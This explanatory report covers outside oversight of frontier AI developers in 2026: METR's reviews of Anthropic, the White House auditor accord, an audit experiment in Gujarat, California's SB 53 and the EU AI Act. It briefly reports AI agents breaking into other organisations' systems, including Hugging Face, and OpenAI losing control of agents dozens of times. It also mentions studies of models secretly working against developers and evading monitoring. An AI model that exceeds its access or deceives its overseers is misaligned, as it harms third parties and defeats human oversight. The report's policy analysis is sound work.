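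METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met by a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so METR's central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

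That helps explain the cautious conclusion of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR's work may have contributed to the announcement, but Anthropic had the same data and was already preparing its own analysis.

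The public could see only part of the basis for METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could share its highest-level conclusions, but it found some of the redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

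| Review | What the company could do | What it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Check the text before publication | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Redact, or veto publication | One detail, which METR reworded |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact its own confidential information, or withdraw silently | Some supporting details |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 | Redact, or veto publication | Nothing |
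| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed the most material from the review in which the reviewer had the deepest access, even though it had broader formal powers over some of the other reviews. When a reviewer learns few secrets, the company has little to redact, so a lack of redactions may reflect shallow access.

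Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing exactly what was causing the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it, increasing the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason contributed.

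In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned in September against relying on private judgement. Developers do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore considers it premature to talk of "verifying" a company's safety, and argues that other researchers need to see the evidence to work out what good standards would be. The November assessment supports this argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second opinion would be most useful in such cases.

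### How independent METR is

Anthropic largely set the scope of the risk report reviews. It wrote the claims and decided which models and dangers to cover. METR assessed the result, though it could complain about omissions. METR had more control over the Frontier Risk Report. In the study of research acceleration, METR agreed in advance on a wide scope for the interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of the data.

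METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, unlike the auditors that some developers pay. However, companies give it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Anthropic writes that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to be financially independent by that standard, but its operational independence is more doubtful because it cannot do this work without Anthropic's consent.

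METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to recuse itself, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is hard to dispute. The conflict of interest is also real, but METR's reviews are more critical than one would expect from a captive reviewer. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate twice in 2026, and Anthropic still gave it more access.

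Harsh reviews could still lead companies to deny METR future access, which would leave it unable to warn anyone. The companies choose their evaluators, and CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI nevertheless signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors on November 16. So criticizing a developer's evidence has not shut METR out so far. But METR has agreed in every review of Anthropic's risk reports that the risk was low or very low. It has never had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to keep using, and nobody knows whether METR would keep its access if it did.

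## The 2026 White House accord and auditors hired by the companies

METR takes no payment from the companies it reviews. In most industries, the client pays the auditor, and six American AI companies are moving towards that model. In an accord they signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, they promised to let outsiders assess their safety controls. In December they agreed to hire those outsiders by the end of the year.

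### The text of the accord

The accord's full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump signed the one-page text with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. The same day, he told federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The accord does not bind Microsoft or Amazon even morally, although both have safety frameworks.

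The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company agreed to four steps:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
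2. **Internal monitoring.** A team inside the company checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives the reports of the internal and external reviewers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

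The wording about hacking probably reflects recent embarrassments. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They said that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but committed to the steps whether or not that happens. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies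 were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The accord still makes a real addition on paper by committing six companies to having an external auditor. It doesn't promise auditors the freedom to report without interference, which was also missing from all twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

The phrase "operating as intended" lets the company set the standard, because the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests, an auditor who finds that it stops 90% can report that the control works, without asking whether 90% is enough or whether the company should have restricted the model earlier. The accord therefore deals mainly with whether a company follows its own policy, which is worth checking, but it leaves the company to set its own thresholds.

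### Deadlines without criteria

On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. The White House published the resulting dates that evening, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
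| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors could start a month before the companies hiring them have finished writing the rules, which is odd because a financial auditor checks accounts against accounting rules that already exist. An auditor hired early could help improve the rules, but would then be checking its own advice. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has reported because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. The meeting itself is not guaranteed, since the companies only "will aim to" hold it, in the White House wording that CNA (2026) quotes.

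The accord sets dates but leaves the content of the audits open. The government did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the four steps.

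The accord's rules for handling results are just as loose. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four steps gives the public or the government a right to see the report. Officials could learn that all six companies had hired auditors and never find out what the auditors concluded. If the findings are bad, the company is supposed to fix the problem, and its own board committee judges whether it has. The steps don't require the company to delay a release in the meantime.

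### What a serious audit would involve

Eight months before the accord, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described a much more demanding kind of audit. The auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. This would require secure access to non-public information. The paper's many contributors include employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all evaluate models, so it is partly a proposal by prospective auditors, who also know better than most what companies withhold.

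The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
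- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take still less on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, technically or organisationally.

Auditors' access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It may include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

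A company might claim that a filter screens every request about biological weapons. A first-level auditor might attack the filter on a system the company supplies, and accept the company's word that every customer gets the same filter. A second-level auditor would have reason to ask for deployment records, talk to the engineers who can switch the filter off, and find out whether it covers employees using the model internally. A company determined to hide something could probably still do so at the second level.

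Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies, including their internal use of models and their protection against theft. The accord covers training as well as deployment, but its list of controls doesn't mention theft. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. Developers change their products so often that a finding may be misleading within days or weeks. The accord sets no interval for repeating an audit.

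Auditors who attack a model or publish criticism may fear lawsuits, so the paper recommends safe harbours, which are legal protections for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would depend on auditors following established best practices, and the paper adds that they should avoid "a liability gap", where nobody is held responsible for harm. Such a gap could arise if legislators turned the accord into law carelessly. If a company could defend itself in court by producing an audit certificate, it would have an incentive to buy the least thorough audit that qualified, and people harmed by its model could be worse off than if it had never hired an auditor.

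### The first evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have already started bringing in evaluators. OpenAI's November 16 agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and the company said the work supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the project, evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

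This is far more than a customer can see, and OpenAI chose credible evaluators. But in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation team and selects the employees they may speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. thezvi welcomed the agreements but noticed that OpenAI had linked them to the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, which looked like a retreat.

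Control over interviews may be the most damaging of these limits. Evaluators interview staff partly to check the company's official answers, and a company with something to hide would not pick the employee most likely to contradict it. Time also matters. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated on site for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

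OpenAI's rules for its pilot cover some of what the accord leaves out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company had also published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which gives it time to fix problems before the assessors publish. Such a delay is normal for security flaws and sensible here, as long as it has a limit.

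Goodfire's role is more awkward because its researchers will help OpenAI debug models and improve their alignment during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, though it will also publish findings. This work may well make the models safer, but Desai warns that an evaluator who helped design a company's controls cannot easily be objective about them. The same would apply to Goodfire if it later judged models it had helped to fix.

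Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture on September 18. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow release decisions and check whether the company keeps its commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly, but it said that in the long run "funding should come from pooled or government sources", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports.

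Payment is only part of Accenture's conflict of interest. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for independence. One was that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, even if its evaluators are honest.

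### When the client chooses and pays

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to go easy on it. Measuring the effect requires knowing what an honest audit would have found, which usually nobody knows. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) solved this problem in an experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

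Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution and report to both the plant and the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants could reportedly buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings, so some auditors were presumably inventing the readings.

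The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool. It was a flat rate, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
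- An independent technical agency returned unannounced to a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated the readings. Auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20%.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the agency made surprise visits to a sample of them too, and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones.

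Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, a drop of 23 percentage points. They also reported higher pollution readings, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap between reported and true levels under the old system. When the researchers compared the same auditors across both groups of plants, they found that the auditors reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come simply from bringing in more honest people.

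About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution from plants in the reformed group had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not experimentally separate the effect of each one. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They warned that the results might not apply to other industries.

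### What could carry over to AI

Pooled payment would be the easiest change to copy. The six companies could pay into a common fund without waiting for a law, and Anthropic already says it favours something similar. They could also let a third party assign their auditors, though each would have to give up its veto over who sees its secrets. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and some of them have ties to a developer.

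Auditors' fees need to be set carefully. Gujarat's auditors were paid too little to do the work, which is unlikely to be a problem in a partnership worth billions. Higher pay can encourage honesty because an auditor has more to lose if caught lying. But if the client controls the contract, a large fee also gives the auditor more reason to hide unfavorable findings.

Repeat checks would work for some controls. A second team could remeasure how often a filter blocks dangerous requests, or check again whether the company's logs are complete. The checks would have to be much more frequent, though. If each audit has an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89% chance that at least one will be checked. An auditor with only one AI company as a client would face just a 20% chance, so it would make sense to repeat part of every audit.

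Paying evaluators for accuracy is much less promising. Pollution has a legal limit and an instrument that measures it, but no instrument can measure whether a model's risk is "low". Two honest evaluators may disagree, and if their pay depended on matching each other, they would have a reason to give the conventional answer. The method suits narrow, repeatable measurements and could do harm elsewhere.

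The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could fine or close plants that broke pollution limits, and a plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity. These powers had not made the old audits honest. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, and the industry went to court to end the audit requirement, arguing that nobody acted on the results. Once the reports became credible, plants presumably expected the regulator to use them. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst violators, which would explain why the dirtiest plants improved most.

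Both groups of plants faced the same sanctions, so the experiment could not measure what honest audits achieve without sanctions. It gives good reason to think that changing who selects, pays and checks auditors would make reports on AI companies more truthful, but much weaker reason to expect the companies to become safer as a result. Even the improvement in truthfulness may have depended partly on government power, because the plants' auditors could lose their certification, while no body can bar an AI auditor from practising.

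Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, with government approval of its standards and authority to revoke accreditation. American financial auditing has had an oversight body since 2002, but companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress left that requirement out of the law that created the body.

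The paper also suggests requiring audits in public procurement, especially for health and defence. This would give the government some leverage over the six companies without a general licensing law. If officials could see the audit reports, they could decline to buy from a developer whose audit was too shallow or whose results were bad.

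## California's law requires disclosure but leaves thresholds to developers

Unlike the White House accord, California's law is binding. Since January 1, 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, but it cannot tell the developer where to set its thresholds.

### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

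SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers need not count information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

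A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include how it defines and assesses capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies as a result, how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover technical standards, updates, protection of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance and the risks of internal use.

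The law requires four main kinds of document:

| Document | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a model, including risk assessments and their results | By the time of release | The public |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), in confidence |
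| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, in confidence |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they never release outside the company, so the public may learn nothing about it.

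Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whether the developer fails to file a document, hides an incident, makes a materially misleading statement about risk or breaks its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the leading developers take in far more.

### Why legislators left thresholds alone

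Newsom had vetoed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed a "trust but verify" approach.

Legislators later removed much of the verification from SB 53. In July 2025 they added a duty to hire an outside evaluator, but they dropped it before the final vote, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), they also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some categories of incident to cases where harm had occurred, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Earlier drafts also let the Attorney General revise key definitions by regulation. Under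 the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, gives the best defence of the remaining law. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in ineffective policies because AI changes so fast, while late rules may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it for public bodies to check.

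This is a sensible plan, but SB 53 gives the state few ways to check on developers. Cal OES must review incident reports, but under the law it cannot test a model, inspect a company or demand the full assessment behind a summary. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list decisions officials still face, including how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

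Three people who worked on the Carnegie report now have a direct stake in those choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its authors, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Another author, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. According to the report, all three did their work on it before they moved. The moves don't undermine the report's reasoning, but they show that the companies and the state recruit from the same small pool of experts.

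### A developer with a very high threshold

Suppose a large developer sets only one biological threshold, which a model crosses if it can create a new pandemic virus without a human expert. The developer's framework includes no special safeguards for models below that level. Its next model falls well short of the threshold but could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, which is roughly the level of capability at which Anthropic's stronger safeguards begin.

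The law only requires the developer to describe its approach. The framework describes how the company defines and assesses its threshold, so it probably complies. The Attorney General could argue that the threshold is too high to identify catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, since a known weapon can easily kill more than 50 people. That argument would be hard to win because legislative staff at the California Assembly wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

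The company can therefore release the model. It must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, but the summary might not mention known weapons if the framework calls only for tests of the pandemic threshold. The state cannot use SB 53 to order another test, lower the threshold or delay the release.

The state would have a better case if the company announced that its model posed no catastrophic risk while its own tests suggested otherwise. The legal definition of catastrophic risk applies to such a statement, however high the company sets its threshold. The company could defend itself by showing that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. It could also avoid making such a statement by claiming only that the model was below its threshold, which would be true.

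If a later model crossed the threshold and the company released it without the promised safeguards, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But the company could raise the threshold before the release. It would have to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, but it would not need anyone's approval, and SB 53 sets no test for whether the reasons are good enough.

### The first year of filings

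Cal OES was not fully ready when the law took effect. Early in the year it offered only contact details for sending reports, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers. It has since opened a secure portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal but gives no figures on what developers have filed. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 2027. The public therefore cannot tell how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

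Developers may have had to report very few incidents. CalMatters notes that the law sets a high bar, and that advocates want to lower it to cover cases like OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July. Three of the four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, which does not require anyone to be hurt, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack might fit that description, but a company could dispute almost every part of it.

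### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a company had broken the law came within six weeks. On February 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it High for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

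OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, who concluded that the model lacked this ability.

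OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes a model that can take on "long-running tasks" while a user steers it. That is compatible with OpenAI's position, since working for a long time under supervision is different from working alone. But that position depended on a distinction that OpenAI drew and measured itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, didn't find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

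The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December, no penalty or judgment under SB 53 had become public, so developers still did not know whether an ambiguous promise would protect them in court.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

The state's most forceful action so far relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and soon afterwards subpoenaed OpenAI, as the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the two claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, which includes misleading statements about safety.

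He seeks a penalty of only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. But he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, as the Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). SB 53 provides neither remedy against a developer that breaks its framework. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order to change how it tests models would probably matter much more than a $1 million fine.

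The investigation also produced information that the public could not get from SB 53's confidential filings. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office still does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

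OpenAI objects that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

### New York and Illinois

Other states have copied the basic design. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An early version of the act would have required outside evaluations, but CSIS reports that legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

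Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, went further by requiring outside evaluation. This would help in cases like GPT-5.3-Codex, because someone other than the company would judge whether the company had followed its framework. It would help less when a threshold is too high, because an evaluator who only compares a company's conduct with its own policy would have to pass the developer with the pandemic threshold.

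These laws could be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration wants Congress to override them with a lighter national standard. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, would prefer that his law become the national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

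### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Requiring companies to follow their own policies can discourage them from making clear promises. One developer might promise not to release any model that scores above 60% on a named test until outside attackers have spent 100 hours failing to break its safeguards. Another might promise safeguards "appropriate to the risk". Both have described their approach, but if the first developer stops after 90 hours, it has broken the law, even if its model is much safer than the second's. The second has promised so little that the Attorney General would struggle to prove a violation. A cautious company lawyer would therefore recommend the second wording, even to a company that intended to complete all 100 hours.

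The strength of this incentive in practice is unclear. xAI and Google DeepMind were already weakening some of their commitments before SB 53 took effect, and Google DeepMind tightened others in April 2026, when the law was in force. The $1 million penalty is also small for a rich company. If it is too little to make the company keep a promise, it is probably too little to make it weaken one. A lawsuit and headlines about breaking the law would do more damage, but a company that publicly weakens its framework also risks criticism, and SB 53 requires it to publish its reasons.

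The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute better supports the narrower point that ambiguity helps a company once someone accuses it of a breach. If OpenAI had clearly required the safeguards for every model rated High for cybersecurity, the Midas Project would have had a strong case. If it had clearly limited them to models with long-range autonomy, the dispute would have been about whether the model had that autonomy. The ambiguous wording let OpenAI settle the meaning in a document it published with the model.

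Vague frameworks also weaken the main argument for SB 53 because they produce poor evidence. To write good rules on thresholds, legislators need to know which test results led a company to add which safeguards, and whether those safeguards worked. They learn almost nothing from a promise to do what is "appropriate". Disclosure has been more useful for checking whether companies keep their promises. The Midas Project built its case from documents OpenAI had published.

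So far, there is little public sign that SB 53's filings have shaped the next round of rules. CalMatters attributes Newsom's September 18 executive order, which asked for tougher proposals, to public alarm over cyberattacks by AI agents. OpenAI itself had announced the Hugging Face attack. Officials may have learned more from confidential reports, but outsiders cannot tell.

California could give developers less reason to be vague, even if it doesn't choose the thresholds itself. For example, it could require every framework to state which test result triggers which safeguard, and let each company pick the numbers. Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to impose this requirement, so the Legislature would probably have to pass it.

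In September, Newsom signed two bills that take a first step toward outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. His November 18 recommendations, which are still proposals, go much further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. A strong baseline would stop developers from escaping their duties by promising very little, but the state would then have to decide how much danger is too much, a decision legislators left to the companies in 2025.

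## The European Union before and after its enforcement powers began

Developers in the European Union also choose their own thresholds, but they must justify them to a regulator that can now act if it disagrees. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, have had legal duties since August 2, 2025. The European Commission's AI Office supervised these developers during the first year, but the Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate them, order changes or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

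### The Code of Practice

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those advanced enough to cause very large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware.

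In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how a company can meet the Act's requirements. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which appears in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The experts assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. But in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the computing threshold within a few years.

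A company that signs the chapter agrees to write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. At least once a year, the company checks whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate.

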